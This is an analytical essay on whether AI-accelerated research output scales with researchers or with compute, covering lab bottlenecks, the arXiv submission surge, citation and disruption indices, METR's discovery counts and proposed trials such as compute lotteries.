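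In the two more ambitious scenarios, the formula gives lower figures than Anthropic does: 3.4 when AI does 75% of the hours, and 2.3 for a field where 40% of the work is physical and AI does the rest. Anthropic's figures are presumably higher because its model lets researchers do more of the work that AI speeds up, for example by planning and analysing each experiment more thoroughly. An elasticity of substitution of about 0.5 between physical and other work would raise the 2.3 to 3.3. The laboratory figures therefore depend on how far extra analysis can make up for missing experiments, which is an empirical question.

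The limit of 16 comes from the assumed price of AI and would rise if AI became cheaper. In a field with no physical work, halving the cost of AI would roughly double output again. In the chemistry example with a fixed mix of tasks, making AI free would raise output only from 2.3 to 2.5 times its original level. A fall in chip prices could therefore raise output much more in statistics than in chemistry.

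Full automation also leaves no time for people to check the work. If a person spent 15 minutes checking each hour of work that AI took over, that hour would cost about $30 instead of $6, and the ceiling would fall from 16 to about 3. Nearly half of the respondents in Google's survey who save time with AI already spend a larger share than that on checking. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) adds that the simulations do not fully account for equipment and materials, or for the quality of the hypotheses. Anthropic presents the results as scenarios based on its assumptions, not as forecasts.

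### The slowest step in different fields

Mathematics comes closest to Anthropic's highest scenario because it has no laboratory work and a computer can check a formal proof. The number of proofs could therefore grow with compute until good problems, or people to understand the proofs, became scarce.

Computational science is also well placed to benefit from AI. Codreanu told Gamble that researchers in computational fields can test their ideas entirely on computers, but are still constrained by access to compute, the cost of large simulations and the supply of good data and benchmarks. Money for compute eases the first two constraints. It helps less with data, because an ocean simulation is only as trustworthy as the measurements people have taken to check it.

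In wet-lab biology, checking an AI system's prediction usually means doing the experiment. A model can predict within minutes what a protein does, but a scientist then has to make the protein and test it in a living system. Anthropic estimates that physical work takes about 40% of research hours in biomedicine, chemistry, materials science and agriculture. In Google's survey, researchers in health and life sciences reported spending a larger share of their saved time on validation than those in any other field. When Anthropic reported on Claude's protein binders, it noted that verifying results is more complex and expensive in the life sciences than in mathematics.

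Clinical trials are slower still, and drugs found with AI need them as much as any others. Insilico Medicine, which uses AI to find drugs, has had to run patient trials of rentosertib, its experimental drug for lung scarring.

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has said that designing a drug takes ten years on average and that AI might cut this to months or even weeks. Such figures usually include clinical trials, and more compute cannot make patients respond to a drug sooner. If the ten years include six years of trials, making everything before the trials instant would speed up the whole process by only about 1.7 times.

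A long step, such as a clinical trial, delays output but doesn't necessarily limit it. Testing ten drugs at once takes as long as testing one and can produce up to ten times as many approvals, given enough money and patients. AI could also raise the share of trials that succeed. If better design raised the share of candidates that reach patients from one in ten to two in ten, the same number of trials would yield twice as many new drugs. This is the multiplying effect in the NBER model, and in medicine it may matter more than speed.

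Long trials slow research more when each result guides the next attempt. A company that has to run three three-year trials in sequence must wait nine years, no matter how many candidates its AI systems design in the meantime.

### Can robots make laboratory work scale with money?

Robotic laboratories could remove part of this limit by replacing technicians with machines, which a research institute can buy as it buys chips. The size of the effect depends on what the robots cost as well as what they can do. In the chemistry example, AI that does all the non-physical work lets the same budget produce 2.3 times as much research. If robots also did half the laboratory work at half the cost of people, the figure would rise to 3.0. If they did all the laboratory work, it would be 4.2 at half the cost of people and nearly 13 at a tenth of the cost.

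James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford University who builds AI systems for research, told Hall that automated laboratories can currently handle only limited kinds of experiments, "mostly some chemistry experiments", and that work with animals is much harder. He also said these laboratories can be prohibitively expensive. Robots that handle real materials create safety problems that software does not, and data for training models of complex experiments are hard to get.

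Even with capable robots, a laboratory that wanted to run ten times as many experiments would need roughly ten times as many machines, samples and chemicals, and there is no evidence that their prices will fall as fast as the price of compute. Cells would still take days to grow and mice months to age, although robots could run many experiments in parallel and work through the night. Laboratory output could then rise with total research spending without a matching rise in staff, but spending more on chips alone would add little.

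## What counts of papers, citations and discoveries measure

Nobody can count new knowledge directly, so economists and others measure scientific output by counting things that usually come with it, such as papers, patents and solved problems. AI makes several of these much easier to produce, so their numbers can now rise faster than knowledge does.

The table compares the main measures. The delay is the rough time between finishing the research and having a usable figure.

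| Measure | What it captures | How AI can inflate it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | Results that authors thought worth writing up | Faster writing, one study split into several papers | Days for preprints, often a year or more for journals |
| Papers per author | How many papers each scientist has a part in | The same, plus longer author lists | As for papers |
| Citations | How much later authors use or notice a paper | More papers handing out citations, invented references | Several years |
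| Disruption scores | Whether later authors cite a paper without the work it builds on | Changes in citing habits, which can also lower the score | Five to ten years |
| Patents | Inventions that somebody wants to protect | Faster drafting of applications | About 18 months to publication, longer to a grant |
| Solved problems | Answers to questions people had already asked | Large numbers of easy problems | Days if a computer checks the proof, otherwise months or years |
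| Performance records | Improvements on a fixed test | Exploiting loopholes in the test | Days or weeks |

Performance records are quick and fairly hard to inflate, but few subjects have them. Patents don't cover what companies keep secret, which probably includes many of the AI companies' best training methods.

### The surge in preprints

Many physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post their papers on arXiv, the world's largest preprint server. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions grew by about 10% a year over the first eight years and 40% a year over the last two. The world's research workforce grows by only about 4% a year, so at first sight scientific output seems no longer to depend on the number of researchers.

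Much of the surge is very recent. In *Where is the acceleration of science?*, Brand (2026) looked for signs of faster research in about 20 years of arXiv records and the full text of some 70,000 papers. Yearly output in arXiv's AI category had more than quadrupled within a few years by the time Brand published the results in June. In other categories, Brand found only a weak acceleration, concentrated in some fields.

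In a survey of discovery rates published in August, METR counted 377 submissions in combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging) for January 2026, close to the 2025 average of 368 a month, and 743 for July. In a post criticizing arXiv's response, Avasthi (2026) notes that submissions to the site's AI category grew more than sixfold in the two years to September.

arXiv responded on October 1 by limiting every submitter to two new papers a month and three active submissions at a time. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Submissions rose to a record 42,152 in October, 4% more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Growth of 40% a year is about 3% a month, so the cap had no visible effect on the total in its first month.

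This is not very surprising, because few scientists write more than two papers a month and the limit applies only to the person who submits a paper. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round it by taking turns to submit.

### Why the surge is not a count of discoveries

The monthly figures count submissions, including those that arXiv's volunteer moderators later reject. Gault (2026), in 404 Media, quotes arXiv as seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope" and more "salami" papers, in which researchers slice one study into several articles. A team that slices a study into three papers triples its paper count without finding anything new. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault that a small share of authors submits many poor papers.

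arXiv has also changed what it accepts. In late 2025 it stopped taking review articles and position papers in computer science unless they had already passed peer review. In January 2026 it began to require new authors to get an endorsement from an established one, and in May it announced one-year bans for authors who submit AI "slop". Avasthi objects that the time of volunteer moderators, rather than the amount of science people do, now determines how much enters the record. If submissions level off in 2027, nobody will be able to tell from the total whether research slowed down or the rules held it back.

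Brand looked for progress that a count of papers would miss. The number of theorems per paper has stayed flat, though it might have risen if AI helped mathematicians prove more. Brand also had AI models check 4,800 proofs. The error rate did not fall after 2022 and seems to have risen in 2025, although authors who use AI to review their work should make fewer mistakes of the kind AI can catch. Some of the errors were simple algebra. These results give no sign that the average paper has improved, but they don't rule out progress, since more papers with the same number of theorems each still means more theorems.

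Papers per author is no better a measure of output. Among people who had posted on arXiv before 2020, the number of papers with each person's name on them has risen clearly since late 2022. If credit for each paper is instead split equally among its co-authors, the count per person is lower and roughly flat, so most of the rise came from longer author lists.

In medicine the extra papers may do harm. *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity* (Spick, Onoja and colleagues, 2026) describes a rapid increase in papers that analyse public health datasets, many with misleading or biologically implausible findings. Such findings can arise by chance. For example, a dataset with 100 possible causes and 50 diseases has 5,000 pairs to test. If none of the causes has any effect, the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance still produces about 250 apparent links, and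 AI makes it easy to write a paper about each one.

Some of the surge is probably real discovery. AI is good at the kind of self-contained problems common in combinatorics, and submissions there doubled just as models became able to solve them. But we can't tell from the arXiv total how much of the surge is discovery.

### How much extra code reaches users

Economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang measured the effect of AI on several stages of software production, from coding activity to finished product. MIT Sloan (2026) reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. Brand, describing the same research, reports that the number of lines of code rose more than tenfold.

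The gain shrinks at each stage, from over 10 times the lines of code to 2.8 times the activity and 1.3 times the releases. On a logarithmic scale, the increase in releases was about a quarter of the increase in activity. A release requires people to decide what the software should do, fit the parts together and test the result, and AI speeds up these steps less than it speeds up writing code. Kwa similarly warns that eight times as much code at Anthropic does not mean eight times as much research.

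If discoveries rose with preprints as software releases rise with coding activity, doubling submissions would mean about 20% more discoveries, though there is no particular reason to expect the same ratio. A preprint is further along than a line of code, since its author considers it finished, but it faces a weaker test than software that has to run on other people's machines. The comparison mainly shows that activity can rise a lot while useful output rises only a little, even when everyone is working in good faith.

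### Citations

Citation counts should help identify important work, because other researchers can ignore a thin paper. Zhou, Zhang and Bi (2026), in *Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices*, tested how well several measures do this, using 10.7 million papers, a few hundred of them linked to honours such as the Nobel Prize and the Turing Award. When one honoured paper and one other paper were picked at random, the honoured one had more citations about 95% of the time, averaged over five kinds of honour. Part of that success is circular, because a prize brings a paper more citations.

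Citations are much less useful for comparing one year with another. If the number of papers doubles and each still has 40 references, the number of citations per year also doubles, even though no paper has become more useful. AI tools can also lengthen reference lists, and some of the references they add don't exist. A study by Zhenyue Zhao, arXiv founder Paul Ginsparg and others, cited in *Ban for Authors Submitting AI Content 'Welcome but Unenforceable'*, found nearly 150,000 invented references in papers posted on preprint servers in 2025.

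Citations also accumulate slowly. Most papers from the summer of 2026 have hardly any yet, so it will take years to learn from citations which of the 743 combinatorics submissions in July mattered.

### Disruption scores

A disruption score is meant to separate papers that change the direction of a field from papers that extend existing work. The standard index is

D = (i − j) / (i + j + k)

where i is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, j the number that cite both, and k the number that cite its references but not the paper itself. The reasoning is that once a breakthrough replaces older work, people stop citing the older work. Scores run from −1 to 1. If six later papers cite a paper alone, four cite it along with its references, and 90 cite only the references, the score is (6 − 4)/100, or 0.02.

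In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk applied the index to 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents and found that average disruption had fallen steeply since the middle of the 20th century. The Economist reports that the finding came up in congressional hearings and in speeches by White House officials.

The main criticism concerns papers with no recorded references. For these, j and k are both zero, so a single citation gives the maximum score of 1. *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) explains that the definition produces this score however ordinary the paper is. Many old papers do have references that the databases failed to record. Vincent Holst and colleagues first argued in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* that a plotting mistake had hidden these papers, which remained in the analysis. *Nature*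 published their critique in August 2026, nearly three years after they submitted it. According to VUB, the Brussels university where Holst works, almost the whole decline disappears once the errors are corrected, but the title of the *Nature* version says only that the errors "can partially drive" it.

Park and his co-authors replied in *Nature* on the same day. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, says they reran the analysis with the critics' own data and statistical model and still found a large decline. An earlier version of the reply, *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2025), reports that the average score fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010 even without zero-reference papers. It also reports that a fifth of the works the team could check in the critics' dataset were not research, including editorials, obituaries and 456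 *For Dummies* guides, which have no references for the dataset to omit.

I think Park and colleagues have the better of the argument about whether the index fell. It matters less than it seems, because the index is a poor measure of breakthroughs. They describe the remaining decline as equal to the gap between an average paper and a Nobel winner's. But in Zhou and colleagues' test, the index picked out the Nobel paper only 53% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. For papers that the journal *Science* had named breakthroughs of the year, it was right 25% of the time, which is worse than guessing. (Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that an honoured paper isn't always a disruptive one.)

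In *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, Larrègue and Gingras (2026) report that Iraq (57.5%) and Nigeria (56%) have the largest shares of disruptive papers in the data behind a recent study of ageing scientists, compared with 26.9% for China. They suggest that the index reflects local citing habits. Jens Newig and thirteen co-authors found in *Is science really running out of disruption?* (2026) that a high score in the social sciences usually reflects noise, such as missing citations or old ideas under new names.

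The choice of index can reverse a finding about how research scales with people. On the standard index, larger teams produce less disruptive papers. *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (2026) argues that this is because larger teams cite more references, which lowers the score. It instead scores each paper against one reference at a time and averages the results, and finds that larger teams produce more disruptive papers. Zhou and colleagues found that longer reference lists raise this alternative score, and that it rates review articles as more disruptive than original research. We can't conclude from either index whether adding people to a team helps.

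Patent data have similar gaps. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) cites a re-analysis that restored missing patent citations and found rising disruption in several areas of information technology.

Even if the disruption index measured disruption perfectly, its scores would settle too slowly to answer the present question. On the standard index and four variants, more than 60% of papers scored higher ten years after publication than after five. Scores for this year's AI-assisted papers will not settle until the 2030s.

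### Has production outrun progress?

In *Could AI slow science?*, Narayanan and Kapoor call the gap between the number of papers and the advance of knowledge the "production-progress paradox". The number of papers published each year rose 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, but in their reading progress stayed constant or slowed. They expect AI to widen the gap. They compare speeding up production to adding lanes to a highway when the delay is caused by a toll booth.

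Two of their five lines of evidence are disruption scores and Bloom and colleagues' finding that research productivity is falling. The other three don't rely on either. The number of distinct phrases in paper titles, a rough measure of how many ideas scientists are working on, stopped growing in the early 2000s. When Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen asked scientists to compare Nobel-winning discoveries from different decades, the scientists rated early and recent ones as about equally important. And the share of Nobel-winning work published in the 20 years before the prize fell from 90% for prizes awarded in 1970 to 50% for those awarded in 2015.

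All of these measures have weaknesses, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge. Prize committees honour about the same number of discoveries each year, so a boom in discoveries would not produce more prizes. It could make deserving work wait longer for a prize, and winners would then be older, which looks just like a slowdown. Narayanan and Kapoor consider it very clear that progress has slowed relative to the people and money that go into it, but less clear what has happened to progress overall. The first claim is weaker, but it is well supported and is enough to make paper counts a bad measure of progress.

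Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation is more speculative. A scientist can read only so many papers. If she reads 200 of the 2,000 that her field publishes each year, a new paper has a 10% chance of reaching her, and if the field's output doubles, the chance drops to 5%. Authors then have less reason to risk an unfamiliar idea that few people will notice. Johan Chu and James Evans, whom they quote, found that in very large fields, large numbers of new papers entrench the ones that are already highly cited. If this is right, compute used to write more papers could have an output elasticity below zero.

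AI might also weaken this mechanism, because a system that reads 1,500 papers in one run can take in far more than a person can. But it might still miss an unfamiliar idea. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that existing search tools such as Google Scholar already steer people towards well-known papers.

They also give examples of research output that achieved little. Errors in the use of machine learning have affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields. A review of over 400 papers on diagnosing COVID-19 with AI found that none had produced a clinically useful tool, though a bibliometric database would count them all as output.

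Since Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, AI has proved famous conjectures. This shows that AI can contribute to progress as well as production, but not how much progress comes with each additional paper.

### METR's survey of discoveries

METR tried to avoid these problems by counting discoveries directly. For its August survey, it gathered every public data series it could find in software security, mathematics and algorithms, and looked for a change of slope around January 2026. It counted any advance in public knowledge as a discovery, whether or not AI contributed. METR found a sharp acceleration in the discovery of software vulnerabilities, some acceleration in mathematics and no clear acceleration in optimisation.

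A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use to break into a system. The pace in the table assumes that the rest of 2026 continues at the same rate.

| Software | Flaws disclosed in 2025 | In 2026, up to | Pace relative to 2025 | Credited to AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL (data transfer) | 9 | 36 (June 24) | 8 times | 15 |
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 6 | 39 (August 5) | 11 times | 18, perhaps 27 |
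| Firefox (web browser) | 210 | 342 (August 4) | 2.8 times | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (August 11) | 2.5 times | 26 |

The extra discoveries are less serious on average. In cURL, 12 of the 15 flaws credited to AI were of low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21. The security firm VulnCheck counted 45% more known flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10% more that attackers had exploited. Exploitation often comes months or years after disclosure, so the 10% figure may still rise.

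For mathematics, METR used lists of open problems that people drew up before AI could solve them. By mid-August, AI had helped to solve two problems from these lists and half of a third. One of the two was the Jacobian conjecture, from a list that Stephen Smale published in 1998. The other and the half-solved problem were from the mathematician Ben Green's list of 100 problems. Ma, Tang and Xu solved one more of Green's problems and did not credit AI.

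METR calls this weak evidence, and a rough calculation supports that. Mathematicians had been solving just under two of Green's problems a year. At that rate, three or more solutions would appear by mid-August by chance in about one year out of nine. Solutions to the longer list of problems posed by Paul Erdős show a clearer rise, first in 2024 and again in 2026, along with a burst of AI solutions. But METR had to infer the dates from the papers cited, and Thomas Bloom, who maintains the list, warns that some solutions were decades old before anybody recorded them. Solutions to a list of 78 problems in computational geometry show no acceleration.

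Optimisation means improving a number, such as the speed of a program. METR followed seven series.

| Series | Recent progress | Credited to AI |
|---|---|---|
| NanoGPT speedrun | Regular since September 2025 | Five contributions |
| CIFAR-10 speedrun (image recognition) | Newest record 23% faster than the last | The newest record |
| Stockfish (chess program) | About 50 Elo points a year since 2013 | One small speed improvement |
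| Gurobi (planning software) | Yearly gains of 13%, 9%, 13% and 0.6% from 2022 to 2025 | None |
| MIPLIB (planning problems) | Most improvements in 2019 and 2020 | None stated |
| Hutter Prize (text compression) | No new record since October 2023 | None |
| Exponent for matrix multiplication | From 2.3755 in 1990 to 2.3713 in 2024 | None |

METR found this puzzling because a research group had reported in January that a simple AI system had, at trivial cost, improved on the best known results for all five optimisation problems it tried.

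### What has changed since August

Lists of famous problems are too short, and overlap too much, to measure a rate of discovery. In METR's survey, only one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, the Poincaré conjecture, had been solved, and none of the solutions to Hilbert's problems of 1900 involved AI. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November made both entries out of date. The hypothesis is also on Smale's list, so one proof adds a solved problem to three of METR's series. The conjecture about waves that OpenAI's models proved in October and the invariant subspace problem are not on any of the three lists. Still, results of this calibre within two months make an acceleration in mathematics much more likely than it seemed in August.

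METR found that the US national vulnerability database had already matched its 2025 total by early August 2026. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that the year's total had passed 100,000 by mid-November, over twice the 2025 figure. If the two counts are comparable, the pace roughly doubled again after early August. Clubic also reports that the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, which would mean that the number of exploited flaws doubled too, a much larger rise than METR found.

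### Why some counts rose and others did not

METR offers four possible explanations for the differences between fields. People may have spent far more on inference compute to search for vulnerabilities than to improve chess programs; Anthropic alone is donating up to $100 million in credits for finding and fixing flaws. AI may be better at some kinds of problem. Companies may keep some discoveries secret, especially better algorithms for AI. Finally, poor data tend to flatten a curve, so an acceleration that occurred in many fields may be visible only in those with good records.

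Spending can't be the whole explanation, because people have also spent heavily on the NanoGPT speedrun, with "not much coming out of it yet", according to the AI researcher Jerry Tworek, whom METR quotes. The measures may explain part of the contrast. As with ASI-Arch's designs, every new vulnerability adds one to the count, however minor, whereas an optimisation record changes only when somebody beats the best result so far. Old software also contains many flaws that nobody had paid anyone to look for, while volunteers have been testing improvements to Stockfish for over a decade.

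Even a genuine record can overstate a discovery's benefit. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind AI system that searches for better algorithms, sped up an important calculation in Gemini's training by 23%, but this cut total training time by only 1%.

METR warns that AI agents collected and analysed the data, so mistakes probably remain despite its checks. The survey also covers only public discoveries in fields where results are easy to score or verify. Most of biology, chemistry and physics is missing, because scientists there judge each other's work by its quality and have no single number to plot.

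Many of the discoveries came from very general prompts. When Anthropic's staff used an unreleased Claude model to find software flaws, they wrote little more than a request to look for a vulnerability in a program. METR points out that such prompts can still hide a good deal of expert work. None of its series records how much of that work people did, or how much compute went into each discovery. A field's count could therefore have risen because people bought more inference compute, because the models improved, or because more people went looking.

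## What evidence could tell the two inputs apart

Staff, compute and the quality of AI models have mostly grown together. At least four explanations can fit that record, and they lead to very different forecasts.

### Four hypotheses

The staff hypothesis is that output scales with the number of researchers. AI makes each of them more productive, but a new project still needs a person to lead it. The compute hypothesis is that output scales with compute, because AI systems do most of the research and anyone with enough chips can run more of them. The bottleneck hypothesis is that research needs both inputs and the scarcer one limits output. The inflation hypothesis is that AI increases measures of output, such as the number of papers or lines of code, but hardly changes the number of discoveries.

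| Hypothesis | Compute doubles, staff fixed | Staff halve, compute fixed | Researchers lose access to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Little change | Output roughly halves | Output falls once, by the labour uplift, then follows staff as before |
| Compute | Output rises strongly, at most about twofold | Little change | Most output disappears |
| Bottleneck | Large rise if chips are scarce, almost none if people are | Large fall if people are scarce, a smaller one if chips are | Large fall if labour is or becomes scarce, little change if chips remain scarce |
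| Inflation | Counts rise, discoveries don't | Counts fall less than discoveries | Counts fall, discoveries hardly change |

A laboratory that loses access to AI agents can still run simulations and trial training runs on its own computers. If compute matters mainly for such experiments, doubling the laboratory's chips would raise output a great deal, while removing the agents would lower it only a little. We need both tests to learn whether compute matters as equipment or as a source of research labour.

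The bottleneck hypothesis fits any single result easily, since it allows for a large effect or none. To test it, we would have to record beforehand which input each laboratory lacks. If laboratories with long queues for their computers gain most from more chips, and those with idle computers gain most from more researchers, the hypothesis is probably right.

Inflation can occur alongside any of the other three. A field's papers might double because of AI while its discoveries rise by 10% because it hired more scientists. Any study therefore needs a measure of output that faster writing can't raise, such as progress on problems chosen in advance, or ratings by experts who don't know which teams used AI.

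### Why trends can't decide

Imagine a company whose compute doubles whenever its staff grow by 20%, and whose output then rises 1.41 times. If the output elasticity is a for compute and b for staff, then

2^a × 1.2^b = 1.41

This is one equation with two unknowns, so many pairs of elasticities satisfy it. The table shows three of them and what they predict when only one input grows.

| Elasticity of compute | Elasticity of staff | Both grow | Compute doubles, hiring freeze | Staff grow 20%, compute fixed |
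|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.41 times | 1.41 times | No change |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 1.41 times | 1.19 times | 1.19 times |
| 0 | 1.9 | 1.41 times | No change | 1.41 times |

A single year with a hiring freeze could show which row is right. Ten years at the same growth rates would only average out some noise, because each year gives the same equation again.

We could try to narrow the range by ruling out implausible values. At a staff elasticity of 1.9, doubling the staff would nearly quadruple output, while economists usually expect output to less than double. Capping the staff elasticity at 1 leaves a compute elasticity between 0.24 and 0.5. But this assumes nothing else improved. If better AI models alone raised output by 20% a year, the compute range would shift to between 0 and 0.24. Better models can distort any year-to-year comparison, so even a study of a hiring freeze needs a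 comparison group, such as a similar company that got the same models and chips but kept hiring.

A high correlation between compute growth and staff growth makes their separate effects hard to estimate, even if the two don't move in perfect step. At a correlation of 0.95, an analyst needs about ten times as many observations to estimate either elasticity as precisely as with uncorrelated inputs, and at 0.99, about fifty times as many. Companies also have reasons to raise both inputs together. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more compute.

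The freeze would also have to last through several doublings of compute. Suppose the first doubling raises output 1.19 times. With a constant elasticity, each of the next two doublings does the same, and output reaches 1.68 times its starting level. If compute and staff are complements with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, the second doubling adds only about 10% and the third less than 6%, because staff have become the scarce input.

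### Compute by lottery

Ordinary grants of computing time go to promising projects, which would probably have produced more than the others anyway. A funder could remove this problem by awarding chip-hours by lottery among all the projects that reviewers judge worthy of support. The British Academy has awarded small research grants this way since 2022. Winners and losers would get access to new AI models at the same time, so better models would not bias the comparison.

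A trial would need many teams, but not an impossible number. If output typically differs between teams by a factor of two (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale), a trial needs about 63 winners and 63 losers for an 80% chance of detecting a 1.41-fold effect at the usual 5% significance threshold. Detecting a 1.19-fold effect with the same probability takes about 250 of each.

The main confounder in such a trial is that teams can change their staffing and compute after the draw. A team with more chips can attract more people, so its staff is no longer fixed. Losing teams may also rent chips elsewhere, which makes the grant look less useful than it was. The funder would have to track hiring and compute spending in both groups.

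An AI company could run a lottery more easily than a public funder, since it already has to divide its chips between competing experiments. Managers would approve the best proposals as usual and draw lots among those they find hard to rank. The company would lose little by this, because the proposals in the draw looked about equally good, and it would learn how much more research it gets done with an additional chip.

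### Shortages, bans and dismissals

Without a lottery, we have to look for events that changed one input for reasons unrelated to research. The rise in GPU rents in early 2026 is a possible example. University groups that rented chips on a fixed budget lost nearly a quarter of their GPU hours, while groups with their own chips were unaffected. At a compute elasticity of 0.25, the renters' output should have fallen by about 6% relative to the owners'. Both had access to the same new models, but renters may be younger or growing faster than owners, which could also affect their relative output. A simple comparison would need about 1,750 groups of each kind to detect an effect this small, though comparing each group with its own past would require fewer.

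Chip export controls cause a larger and longer shortage. The US has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but the rules did not directly reduce the number of Chinese researchers. The most informative comparison would be between Chinese research fields that need many advanced chips and those that need few. If scientific output follows compute, output in the fields that need many chips should have fallen below its earlier trend.

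The main confounder is China's response to the export controls on chips. Companies could stockpile chips, rent them abroad or buy Chinese ones, and the government could put more money and people into the fields that the controls hit hardest. Chinese researchers can also build on methods that American laboratories publish, so their output does not depend only on their own experiments. A small measured effect on output might therefore mean that compute matters little, or that the controls reduced China's compute less than intended.

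Outages and national bans test what happens when researchers lose access to AI. Most outages are too short to have a detectable effect on a count of papers, since even one that stopped all work for a day would lower a year's output by only about 0.4%. An outage can show an immediate effect on code or on the number of experiments started, but people may postpone that work until the next day or switch to another company's model.

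Italy blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in spring 2023. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used records from the code-sharing site GitHub to compare programmers there with others in Europe. They first reported that Italian output fell by about half for two working days, then recovered as more people used tools to get around the block. In a later version with over 36,000 users, less experienced programmers produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones did worse on routine tasks. The change in results shows how fragile such estimates are. The AI of 2023 could also do far less research than today's.

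Staff cuts are hard to interpret because companies choose when to make them and whom to dismiss. A company that dismisses the weakest tenth of its researchers will lose less than a tenth of its output, which could look like evidence that researchers don't matter. A company may also cut staff because AI can now do their work. Waldinger's study of scientists dismissed by the Nazis avoided the problem of timing, but those scientists were unusually good.

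Random hiring avoids both problems. In some years, the US government has used a lottery to choose among companies' applications for H-1B visas, which go to skilled foreign workers. The economists Kirk Doran, Alexander Gelber and Adam Isen compared winners and losers of the 2006 and 2007 lotteries and found at most a modest effect on patents. But firms that won a visa also hired fewer other workers, so each visa added less than one person to the staff on average. A similar study of AI laboratories would have to measure how much total research staff changed.

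### Trials that vary agents and people

The most direct test would assign both inputs at random. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes that AI companies randomly vary how much research labour and experiment compute each team gets, but acknowledges that this would be expensive. Salaries alone would come to about $25 million for 126 teams of four people working for three months at $95 an hour.

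A cheaper option in the same paper is to use AI agents in place of human researchers. At the $3,000 per agent that Kirgis and colleagues budgeted, 126 runs would cost less than $400,000, excluding the cost of experiments. The trial would measure how output responds to more agents, which we need to know to test the compute hypothesis. We would learn little from it about the value of more people, because copies of one model tend to have the same ideas and people's ideas differ more.

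The cheapest option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice as much of both. Suppose a manager answers 1.3 times, 1.3 times and 1.9 times. Since 1.3 × 1.3 is only 1.69, doubling one input helps more when the other doubles too, as expected if they are complements. If σ were 1, the product of the first two answers would equal the third.

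I doubt that managers can answer precisely enough. With equal weights, doubling one input multiplies the combined research input by 1.33 at σ = 0.5 and by 1.46 at σ = 2, and few people could estimate such a small difference. Surveys of staff at AI companies have already had problems. METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, found that Anthropic's survey on the use of AI provided little evidence about risk. The sample was small, METR had doubts about the framing and detail of the questions, and its own earlier research had shown that well-calibrated answers are hard to get.

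Small changes in the inputs also make trials harder. If a trial doubles each input, distinguishing σ = 0.5 from σ = 1 takes about 4,300 teams, assuming that output is proportional to the combined input and varies between teams as before. If it raises each input tenfold, about 50 teams are enough. Nobody is likely to give randomly chosen teams ten times as many people, but a company could easily run such a trial with agents and chips.

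The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes one comparison of agents and people, from April 2026, on an open-ended AI safety problem. Nine Claude agents closed 97% of the performance gap in the task in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. Two human researchers closed 23% in a week.

At $150 an hour, the researchers' time would have cost about $12,000, so the agents did far better for 1.5 times the money. But this doesn't show how output grows with the number of agents, because nine agents had already closed 97% of the gap and eighteen could hardly have done better. A trial meant to measure elasticities needs a harder problem and several team sizes.

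A trial should also include mixed teams of people and AI. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes regular trials that compare people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI. If adding people to an AI team still improves the result, people are still contributing something. But Chan and colleagues expect mixed teams to do better on vague, long problems and agents alone to do better on well-defined ones, so a trial that used only speed contests would make people look less necessary than they are. Results also depend on the skill of the human participants, which makes trials from different years hard to compare.

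### The records that companies hold

For a study without random assignment, the ideal dataset would have one row for each research project, including those that failed. Each row would list the hours people worked, the compute used for experiments, the inference compute used by AI agents, the version of the AI model and what the project achieved. Outsiders can estimate only totals. Epoch AI, for example, estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

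Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking how far AI has automated AI research. The table lists five that are relevant to the choice between staff and compute, along with other factors that could change those metrics.

| Metric | Possible sign of automation | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Number of researchers | Fewer researchers | Funding cycles, the job market, a change of strategy |
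| Division of compute between uses | More inference by the company's own AI systems | Less efficient use of agents |
| Compute as a share of R&D spending | A rising share | Changes in chip prices or salaries |
| How researchers spend their time | More time directing and checking AI | New company priorities |
| Compute needed to reach a given performance | A faster decline | Better data, larger training runs |

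Chan and colleagues say companies could report the first three fairly easily. They recommend that governments collect the figures on compute and its share of spending confidentially, perhaps publishing only industry totals. This would protect trade secrets, but the totals would hide differences between companies that could help separate the effects of staff and compute.

Chan and colleagues warn that the number of researchers may rise while automation advances, as in Fourie's model of laboratories. Continued hiring therefore doesn't refute the compute hypothesis.

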